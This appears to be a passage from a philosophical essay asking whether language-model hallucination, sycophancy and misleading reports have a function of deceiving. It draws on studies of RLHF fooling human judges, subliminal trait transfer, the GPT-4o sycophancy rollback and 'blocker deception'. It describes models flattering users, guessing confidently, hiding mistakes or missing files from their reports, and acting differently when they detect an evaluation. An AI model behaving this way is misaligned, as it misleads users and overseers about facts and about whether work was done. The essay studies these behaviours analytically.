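The argument about pretraining compares producing true statements with recognising them. Take a mixture that is half valid statements from the training text and half random errors. Use the model to sort it, by accepting every statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture. If the model accepts an error, it also generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. This is the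 main step towards the result

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, err_iiv is the share of the mixture that the model misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often statements above the threshold appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

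A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the model never saw the date, it can tell valid answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so err_iiv is about one half. If δ is zero, more than 99% of its answers will be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Models seldom get capital cities wrong, because those appear many times.

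Pretraining therefore produces false dates without favouring them. At each step it favours the date in the text, but wrong dates keep some probability because the model cannot distinguish them from the right one. Pretraining also favours giving a date where people usually write one.

The argument about persistence is simpler. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". An answer that is right with probability *p* is then worth *p* points on average, so even a blind guess at a birthday, worth 1/365 of a point, beats admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which makes an answer worth

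p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, and abstaining is better. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates the effect with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model first. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. This lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when they deducted a point for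 each error.

These tests don't adjust a model's parameters, but developers use the scores to choose data, methods and checkpoints, which is selection among actual competing versions of a model. A wrong guess and an abstention both score zero, so the tests never favoured false answers. They favoured answering when unsure, because some of the answers are right. In a stock example from the philosophy of biology, most sperm never reach an egg, yet their function is still to fertilise one. Likewise, the function of a confident guess at someone's birthday is to be right, even when the guess is wrong.

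Guessing can have the function of misleading only if it fools somebody. Kalai and colleagues mention that language models grade some of the tests and may occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct. If that happened often, false answers would earn points by passing for true ones, and guessing could have the function of misleading, at least if a grading model can represent something falsely.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen falsehoods more directly. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models to answer factual questions, with rewards that depended only on the final answer. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and about 25% to 55% of the sentences in that reasoning contained a falsehood. If a model places Mount Everest in Arizona, retracts this and then answers correctly, the reward reinforces the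 whole text, including the false claim.

Atmakuru and Goyal used multiple-choice questions to measure how readily the models later recalled these falsehoods. Recall rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points for falsehoods that had appeared in rewarded answers, and by 0.17 points for falsehoods about questions outside the training set. The increase was almost the same whether or not the model had retracted the falsehood. The models also became less likely to abstain on the points they had got wrong.

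Biologists call a similar effect hitchhiking. A useless gene can spread because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome, but this does not give it a function. The reward favoured texts that ended in a right answer, and so also reinforced the falsehoods in them. Misleading people is not the function of these falsehoods on any etiological theory that separates functions from side effects.

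Later training can also make a model more confident in its wrong answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested five pretrained models and their later-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. Wrong answers to which the model assigned a probability of at least 95% were 10 to 35 times as common in the later versions. In Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768. The chat format contributed to the increase, but in three models tested without it, these errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the pretrained versions.

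Huang and colleagues argue that preference training can keep widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers even when the model has no basis for either. When they limited that gap in DPO, high-confidence errors fell by up to 35% compared with standard DPO. So although the model's ignorance dates from pretraining, much of its misplaced confidence comes from later phases, apparently as a side effect of how they work.

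*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found that training on example answers made a model overconfident on questions about dates and periods. Reinforcement learning helped it abstain correctly on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the model answered far more questions that had no answer.

The theories assign guessing different functions, but on all of them it does not deceive as long as no grader was fooled. If past selection counts however long ago it happened, guessing keeps the function of matching text and may add that of getting answers right. On a modern-history theory, guessing has the function of getting answers right only while recent selection rewards accuracy. Recent selection can work both for and against guessing if a developer penalises errors in the last training phase and then releases whichever checkpoint scores highest on an accuracy test. On the continuing-usefulness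 theory, guessing keeps the function of getting answers right for as long as right guesses help a model to get released.

### Agreement before anyone rated it

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on preference training. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that dialogue models echo the views that users express, and Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that people and reward models often prefer well-written sycophantic answers. These findings show that preference training could produce sycophancy, but researchers seldom checked how sycophantic the models were before it.

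Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this in three families of small models whose developers had released checkpoints from each phase. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when a user disputes it, how often it sides with the user's stated opinion (50% would be neutral), and how often it flatters the user in personal advice, such as by accepting the user's framing or avoiding direct guidance. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

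| Test | Model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Siding with an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
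| Flattery in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Flattery generally rose most during instruction tuning. The pretrained models were the most likely to abandon a correct answer, though they gave more malformed replies, which makes their scores less reliable.

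OLMo 3's largest rise in siding with opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked automatically. If all the reward in that phase came from programs that check answers, the extra agreement was a side effect, because such programs have no opinions to agree with.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 training checkpoints from 30 models. In one test story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, for example that this was wrong, and then have the user say confidently that it was acceptable. They measure how much more often the model abandons its verdict after this than after a neutral remark. They need this comparison because models also abandon verdicts without pressure. OLMo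 3 7B did so after 46% of neutral remarks at the end of its first pretraining stage.

In that model, the difference jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps late in pretraining, when its developers added instruction-style text. In Apertus 8B, the difference stayed low until instruction tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Most of the models already yielded to users after pretraining, and later training moved the difference up or down by a median of 0.11. By contrast, a study that Huang and Cai cite found that pretrained models rarely gave up correct answers when a user simply challenged them.

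Later training had much more influence on *which* questions a model yielded on. Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern in released models from earlier checkpoints, after allowing for the verdicts that a model abandons without pressure. For six models that shared a base with other models, predicting from the model's own preference-trained checkpoint removed 85% to 98% of the remaining error, while predicting from the pretrained base removed at most 15%. In the peanut story, the user's opinion raised the chance of abandoning the verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own chat model built from the same Llama base.

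Where agreement originates in training depends partly on how broadly we describe it. A model's general habit of yielding to users usually predates preference training, but a habit of yielding on a particular kind of question may have begun there. A modern-history theorist could call the general habit a leftover and still hold that preference training gave a function to a narrower one, such as accepting wrong dates in captions. The new pattern doesn't establish this by itself, because preference training could have changed which questions a model yields on without favouring agreement on any of them.

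There is some evidence that preference training maintains sycophancy. Yang and colleagues identified a direction in each model's internal states that they could use to make the model more or less sycophantic. In all three model families, preferred answers in the training data activated this direction more strongly than rejected ones. This suggests that preference training favoured something associated with sycophancy, even where the scores hardly changed. But it may have favoured only warmth, since the texts that activated the direction most strongly tended to contain words such as "glad" and "pleased".

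Instruction tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and in each family the four datasets that most activated the direction came from instruction tuning. If next-token training is not selection, much of these models' agreement would have no function at first, however common it was.

But other AI models that had gone through preference training wrote a good part of those examples. Suppose raters rewarded model A for agreeing because it left their false beliefs in place, and developers then trained model B to imitate A's replies. B's habit is a copy of A's, and would have been different if A had corrected people. On Millikan's theory, B's agreement could inherit the function of leaving false beliefs in place, although no rater saw B's replies. A modern-history theorist would have to decide whether A's training belongs to B's recent past, and looking only at B's own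 training phases would not settle that.

The test of whether models abandon correct answers is most similar to the reply about the Golden Gate Bridge, because a model that abandons a correct answer supports a falsehood, whereas siding with somebody's politics need not mislead anyone. Preference training reduced sycophancy on this test in two of the three model families, so these results give little support to the idea that raters selected agreement for its effect on false beliefs.

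If training never rewarded that effect, in these models or in the ones they imitated, agreement is not functionally deceptive under any of the three theories. If training did reward it at some point, the theories disagree in the same way as they do about the reply about the bridge.

### Convincing the raters

The strongest candidates for functional deception are outputs that earn approval by fooling the people who judge them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that ordinary training can produce such outputs by accident. The researchers used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, and asked people to judge whether the outputs were correct. The models became better at convincing the judges without becoming better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong outputs as right (the false-positive rate) rose by 24%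 for the questions and 18% for the programs.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original study's code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the right answer. The code also gave the reward model no story at all. When they reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

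Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had declined slightly in the original setup. When they used the newer model but kept the old truncation, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so truncation does not explain the whole difference. They did not repeat the human judging or retrain the programming model. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model received no story because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

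The criticism weakens the case that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead, but the flawed experiment still illustrates how training could give outputs that function. An answer's reward could depend on how persuasive it was, but hardly on whether it was true. If a model learned to invent quotations because they raised its score, the quotations had the function of making an answer look well supported, even though the training was unrealistic. The corrected run suggests that RLHF does not necessarily select for misleading outputs when the model can find the right answer and the reward can reflect whether it did.

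It is less clear that the function was to mislead *people*. The human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* took part only after training, and had roughly three to ten minutes for each output. During training, an automatic scorer rated the outputs. For the story questions, one version of the scorer had learned from people's preferences between chatbot answers, so human mistakes could have influenced it indirectly. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Software tests have no beliefs, so if the programs fooled the judges, that was a by-product of training them to pass easy tests.

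Suppose a more realistic training run did select answers for fooling raters, and the developers then added a phase in which raters could check everything. Under a theory without a time limit, any such answers that survived would still be deceptive. Under a modern-history theory, they would be vestiges if the final phase was long enough. Under the continuing-usefulness theory, whether they were still deceptive would depend on whether fooling users still helped the model succeed.

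RLHF may also favour answers that raters would approve whether or not they are true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, to mean statements made without regard for their truth. It introduces an index of this indifference and a set of 2,400 test scenarios, and reports that RLHF significantly increased bullshit in models' outputs. The forms it distinguishes include empty rhetoric and paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements.

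An output can be indifferent to truth without having the function of misleading. Raters may like empty rhetoric whatever it leads them to believe, in which case its function is to please them. Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, is more suspicious. If a buyer asks about a car's brakes and the seller replies that the engine is new, the reply helps the seller mainly if the buyer concludes that the brakes are fine. So if RLHF increased paltering because raters drew such conclusions, that would be better evidence of selection for misleading than an increase in rhetoric. Researchers would still have to check that raters approved because of the false conclusion and would have objected had they noticed it.

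### What models read about AI

Pretraining text includes many stories and warnings about AI systems that deceive people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether such text affects behaviour by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of it. Adding documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against people's aims or values, made the models more misaligned. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

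The experiment is better evidence of origin than a comparison of checkpoints because the researchers deliberately varied the pretraining text. Misalignment includes more than deception, though, so the fall from 45% to 9% does not measure how much less often the models misled people.

Pretraining alone would not make such a model's misleading replies functionally deceptive, just as it would not for a model pretrained on swindlers' letters, because pretraining favoured deceitful lines only for matching the training text. On a theory without a time limit, the lines keep the function of continuing such stories. Many people will find it hard to accept that a model's fluent, repeated lies to its users lack the function of misleading. They could say that the model inherits this function from the human lies that its stories imitate, or they could abandon etiological theories and appeal to how people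 use the model.

Later training weakened these effects, so what remained may not have faded yet, and its survival does not show that later training maintained it. On Griffiths's definition, the habit of matching stories about AI keeps its function of predicting text if the later phases were too short for an unrewarded habit to fade. If they were long enough and no later reward supported the habit, it is a vestige. On the continuing-usefulness theory, it is probably a vestige in either case, because matching those stories does little to help an assistant after release.

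Later training could give the same habit a new function. For example, an assistant that learned from fiction to conceal its mistakes might get higher ratings when it does so, because raters don't notice the mistakes. The concealment would then have come from pretraining, but preference training would have selected it because it misled raters. One way to test this would be to repeat the later training with raters who know about every mistake. If concealment then disappeared much faster, the raters' ignorance had been helping to maintain it.

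### Experiments with open models

Outsiders can run experiments like this on models such as OLMo 3, because the developers have released training data and checkpoints from each phase. Tülu 3 is less suitable for questions about pretraining, because it starts from Llama 3.1, and Meta has not released that model's pretraining text.

To test whether preference training maintains a model's habit of accepting false claims, researchers could repeat that training from OLMo 3's instruction-tuned checkpoint without the pairs in which an answer that accepts a false claim is preferred to one that corrects it. Unrelated pairs would replace them to keep the amount of training the same. If the resulting model accepted false claims less often than the released version, the removed pairs had helped to maintain or increase the habit. Comparing the released version's rate with the rate before preference training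 would indicate whether the habit had been maintained or increased.

A further experiment could test whether raters chose the agreeing answers for their courtesy or because of false beliefs. Researchers could make the corrections as warm as the agreeing answers and ask two groups of raters to choose between them, giving only one group the facts. If both groups preferred the corrections, the original raters had probably chosen agreement for its tone. If only the informed group did, the original raters had chosen it because they didn't know the facts.

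OLMo 3 also lets researchers compare different training routes from the same base model. Its developers trained some versions with reinforcement learning directly, without instruction tuning. Using the base model, Huang and Cai could much better predict which questions these versions yielded on, removing 33% to 94% of the remaining error. The base model predicted very little about versions that went through instruction tuning and preference training, so those two phases seem to have changed the pattern of yielding much more than reinforcement learning did on its own.

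Researchers can trace individual falsehoods through training. Atmakuru and Goyal did so in a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. Recall of falsehoods from rewarded answers to trivia questions rose by 4.24 points, compared with 0.66 for falsehoods outside the training set. The same method could trace a particular wrong date from the first answer in which it earned a reward. Preference data record which answer a person chose but usually not what that person believed, so they are less informative about the reasons for the choice.

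## How functions carry over or change when a model is updated

A user who asks about the Golden Gate Bridge in March and again in May may get the same wrong date from two versions of an assistant. Whether the second reply has the same function as the first depends partly on how the developers made the second version. They might have trained the same weights further, trained a new model from scratch to similar specifications, or trained a new model on the old one's answers. Or they might have changed only the system prompt, the written instructions a model receives before each conversation.

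In each case, an etiological theorist needs to know whether the later tendency to agree is a copy of the earlier one. On Millikan's account of reproduction, a copy of a copy still counts as a reproduction, but resemblance alone is not enough. Garson quotes Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg, who trace descent differently. For them, a trait with a function belongs to a "lineage of trait tokens parsed by changes in selection pressures". On their view, one unbroken line of descent can have several segments, with a new one beginning where selection starts to favour something else.

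### Four ways to replace a model

When developers train the same weights further, the tendency to agree usually continues. Millikan treats each repetition of a rewarded behaviour as a copy of earlier ones. Garson suspects that a learner instead keeps one disposition and drops others. On either view, the tendency has a continuous history, and the important question is where to divide that history.

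Neander and Rosenberg's phrase suggests a better way to divide training than counting phases, which is to start a new segment when what raters reward changes. An update that starts to penalise agreement begins a new segment, but splitting a run into rounds does not if the raters want the same things throughout. This makes "recent" less arbitrary, but it is too abrupt by itself, since ten steps of a new reward would cancel a function that took months of training to establish. Griffiths's requirement that an unrewarded habit must have had time to fade would fix that.

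A model trained from scratch inherits no weights from its predecessor. Suppose it agrees with mistaken users as often as its predecessor did, because similar raters scored its answers. Kingsbury's condition for copying isn't met, because the new model would have learned to agree even if the old one had always corrected people. The two habits arose separately, like the wings of birds and bats, so the new habit has to get its function from its own training.

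Developers may copy the training recipe from an earlier model, though. They reuse a reward model because assistants trained with it did well. If those assistants did well partly by agreeing with people, the reward model may have acquired the function of producing agreeable assistants, and the new assistant's habit of agreeing would then have a derived function in Millikan's sense. For this to hold, the developers must have kept the reward model because it had that effect, whether or not they realised it; reusing it is not enough.

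Training a model on its predecessor's answers can copy a habit directly if the answers display it. Changing the instructions leaves the weights and any tendencies they contain the same, but those tendencies now operate on a different input.

### Copying through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can acquire a trait from another model's answers even when the answers are unrelated to that trait. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers and fine-tuned an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

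The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting points. Traits did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a teacher and a student begin with identical parameters, and training then moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ_T. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about J · Δ_T, where J is a matrix that records how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its parameters change by

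Δ_S = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ_T

Here η sets the size of the step and Jᵀ is the transpose of J. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δ_S · Δ_T = η · |J · Δ_T|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. It moves closer whenever the teacher's outputs on those prompts have changed. If the student had started with different parameters, its J would be different and the result would not follow. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. The owl experiment goes beyond the calculation, because that teacher got its preference for owls from instructions rather than training.

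The owl preference meets Kingsbury's condition, because a teacher without it would have written slightly different numbers and the student would not have acquired it. But the student inherits no function along with the preference, because loving owls had no effect that explains why the teacher had the preference.

The habit of agreeing with users could be different. An assistant might agree with mistaken users because, in earlier training, agreement misled raters and won their approval. Its developers then have it solve mathematics problems and train a successor from the same base model on the solutions. The data contain no conversations, yet the successor also agrees with mistaken users. On Millikan's definition, the successor's agreement could have the function of leaving false beliefs in place, since it is copied from a habit that existed because it had that effect. On Neander and Rosenberg's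 idea, a new segment began when training started to favour matching solutions. Agreement was a side effect of that training, and a modern-history theorist could call it a leftover once the training had gone on long enough.

A developer who read all the training data would find no evidence of this inheritance. To establish it, they would need to know which base model each version started from, and preferably repeat the training with a teacher that corrects people.

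### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to the post, each update involves new post-training (the training that follows pretraining), and OpenAI describes post-training as starting from a pretrained base model. If that was the procedure in April, the new version was trained from the same base model as the one it replaced, rather than by further training the old version's weights. The two could still share habits that came from the base model or from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, some of which come from existing models.

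OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the later, more detailed post, the update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback from the buttons probably amplified the shift. It also saw cases where the memory feature made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

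Agreement can spread because a reward favours it or because a penalty on it becomes weaker. Only the reward selects for agreement, so only the reward can give it a function.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two causes combine. Suppose the primary signal scores agreeing with a false claim 0.3 lower than correcting it, while users' clicks score agreeing 0.5 higher. If the reward changes from the primary signal alone to 60% primary signal and 40% clicks, agreement goes from a disadvantage of 0.3 to an advantage of 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.02. Suppose also that the reference model agrees half the time, and that training applies the standard penalty for moving away from it, with β = 0.1. At the optimum, the odds of agreement are e^(−0.3/0.1) under the old reward and e^(0.02/0.1) under the new one, so agreement rises from about 5% of replies to 55%.

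The clicks' share of that increase depends on which change we make first. If we weaken the primary signal first, agreement rises to 14%, which leaves 41 points for the clicks. If we add the clicks first, agreement rises to 27%, so they account for only 22 points. But about three-quarters of the finished model's agreement depends on the clicks, since without them it would agree 14% of the time instead of 55%. On these numbers, agreement would have the function of winning users' approval, even though part of the increase came only from weakening a signal that had limited agreement.

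It is harder to say whether the output would also have the function of misleading users. People can rate an answer as soon as they read it. A user who wrongly believes that a bridge opened in 1927 may approve an answer that confirms this and discover the mistake days later. A reward based on quick reactions therefore favours some answers that users would reject if they knew more. But flattery and encouragement can please someone without giving them a false belief, and much of what OpenAI describes is flattery or encouragement of this sort. The episode is fairly good evidence that feedback can select for approval, but much weaker evidence of functional deception.

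### Choosing between candidate models

Before a release, OpenAI puts a candidate model through automated tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety checks and a trial with a small number of users. This process selects among whole models, as developers do when they choose checkpoints by their test scores.

Etiological theorists already allow for selection of this kind. Garson mentions selection among genes and among groups as well as among individuals. He adds that traits, strictly speaking, help their bearers reproduce and are passed to the offspring, rather than reproducing themselves. A candidate model is a bearer in this sense, and its tendency to agree is one of its traits.

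The April candidate did well in most automated tests, and users in the trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions. If the users liked it because it agreed with them, agreement helped it replace the older version. Selection would then have favoured agreement twice, once among answers during reinforcement learning and once among whole models at launch.

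But the users may have liked its fresher information. Choosing a model means choosing thousands of traits at once, so useless or harmful traits can easily come along with the ones that decided the choice. If a developer always chose from four candidates and agreement had no effect on the choice, the most agreeable candidate would still win one launch in four. It would win five launches in a row only about once in a thousand times, so a long record of such wins would be much better evidence of selection for agreement than any single launch. An even better test would be to train a version of the winning candidate that agrees less but is otherwise as similar as possible, and see whether users still prefer it.

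OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to treat deception, hallucination and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. This changed what selection among candidate models favours, even if the training rewards stayed the same. On Neander and Rosenberg's idea, this change could begin a new segment in the history of the model's habits.

A new test can remove support for an old function of a model's outputs but also give them a new, deceptive one. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for two later models, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than its predecessor had. A candidate that corrected users only in conversations that looked like tests would pass a sycophancy test but keep agreeing with users everywhere else. If developers repeatedly released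 such candidates because the test reassured them, correcting people in tests could acquire the function of misleading the developers. There is no evidence that this happened with GPT-6.2.

### What a rollback restores

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and returned ChatGPT to the earlier version in about 24 hours. Suppose the update had given agreement the function of winning clicks. The restored weights had never been through that training, and their tendency to agree does not descend from the updated version's. The restored model's agreement therefore would not have the new function, just as human hands would not have a function that hands acquired in the chimpanzee lineage after it split from ours.

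Even a theory that sets no time limit gives this result, because it counts all of a trait's own past but none of its relatives' past. For a modern-history theorist, the case shows that "recent" has to be judged by the model's own training history, not just by the calendar. The April training was the most recent event for GPT-4o as a product, but the restored model's recent past is the last training that model itself went through.

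Rolling a model back to older weights also restores the functions its outputs had under those weights. OpenAI describes the earlier version it restored as more balanced, but doesn't describe it as free of sycophancy. If that version's preference training had made some of its agreement functionally deceptive, the rollback restored that deceptive function too.

The rollback was also a choice between two versions that competed for conversations, since a conversation that goes to one cannot go to the other. This resembles the competition for a common resource that Garson's later definition requires. OpenAI chose the older version because it gave more balanced answers. On this reading, that version's tendency to correct people could gain a function without any change to its parameters. Millikan's definition allows a similar conclusion, since OpenAI restored the old weights because of how earlier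 copies had behaved. A correction on April 23 would then have a slightly different history from an identical one on April 30.

A single choice between two versions is weak selection, and it probably matters little here. The primary reward signal had already worked against sycophancy, so correcting people may well have had this function before the choice. The agreement that remained in the restored version gained no function from this choice, because OpenAI restored that version despite it.

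A rollback restores a model's earlier weights, but data collected from the withdrawn version may remain. For several days, people had been clicking on that version's answers. If a developer in this position used those clicks to train a later reward signal, or used the approved answers as training examples, the habit of agreeing could be passed on to a later model. On Millikan's theory, agreement in that model could then inherit the function that the rollback seemed to have ended. On the continuing-usefulness theory, agreement would also need to still be useful there. On the deployment view, agreement's function depends only on what the later model is for, not on this history.

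### When only the instructions change

OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's sycophancy by introducing a new system prompt late on Sunday, the night before the rollback began. The weights that had learned to please users then ran briefly under instructions meant to limit the harm.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes a more lasting fix of this type. The new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

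OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". A model can mislead a user by leaving out a blocker. Suppose a user asks for a summary of five sales files, one of which is missing. The model summarises the other four and reports that the summary is finished without mentioning the missing file, so the user believes that it covers all five. Whether the report is functionally deceptive depends on the function of the habit that produced it.

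A modern-history theorist looks to training for the function of omitting obstacles from reports. Perhaps graders gave higher scores to reports that sounded complete because they did not notice what was missing. Omitting obstacles would then have the function of making unfinished work look finished. Or perhaps training favoured short reports, and the omissions are a side effect. The higher rate in the two tests is consistent with both explanations. In either case, the Codex instructions mask the habit without changing its function, and a customer who runs the same weights without those instructions does not have that protection.

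For a deployment-function theorist, people use Codex as a whole, meaning the model together with its instructions. Programmers use it to get work done and to find out whether it was done. On this view, a report that hides a missing file is a malfunction, and the new instructions repair it, as when someone adjusts a thermostat that reads two degrees too high. The function need not change, because accurate reporting was always part of what Codex was for.

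The modern-history theorist and the deployment theorist can accept the same measurements and predict that the omissions will return if someone removes the instructions. They disagree about how to classify the omissions that remain. If Codex still fails to mention the missing file in one report out of fifty, the modern-history theorist may have to call that report deceptive, provided that training selected the habit because graders didn't know about the omissions. The deployment theorist calls it a fault, unless concealing obstacles serves a purpose for the people who deploy Codex, such as making the product look more reliable than it is.

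The instructions have their own function on either view. Millikan holds that people's conscious purposes have proper functions that match their content, so a sentence an engineer writes to make Codex mention obstacles can derive that function from the engineer's purpose, without any history of selection. A stricter modern-history theorist might attribute the function only after the developers had tried several wordings and kept the one that worked best. Each new session would then receive a copy of a sentence the developers kept because of its effect.

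Instruction tuning favoured following instructions, at least if next-token training counts as selection, and reinforcement learning may have favoured it too. When Codex is instructed to report obstacles and honestly reports the missing file, the report has the derived function of following that instruction, and so of telling the user about the file. A modern-history theorist can therefore accept that a new prompt changes what a model's outputs are for. The same weights can contain an old habit of concealment and a general habit of compliance, and the prompt helps determine which one produces the report.

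The disagreement would shrink if OpenAI trained a later model on reports that Codex had written under these instructions, but left the instructions out of the training data. The owl experiment shows that a trait can pass from a teacher's instructions into a student's weights. If the habit of mentioning obstacles passed on in this way, and training then favoured reports that mentioned them over reports that did not, a modern-history theorist could agree that informing the user had become a function of the model's own habit.
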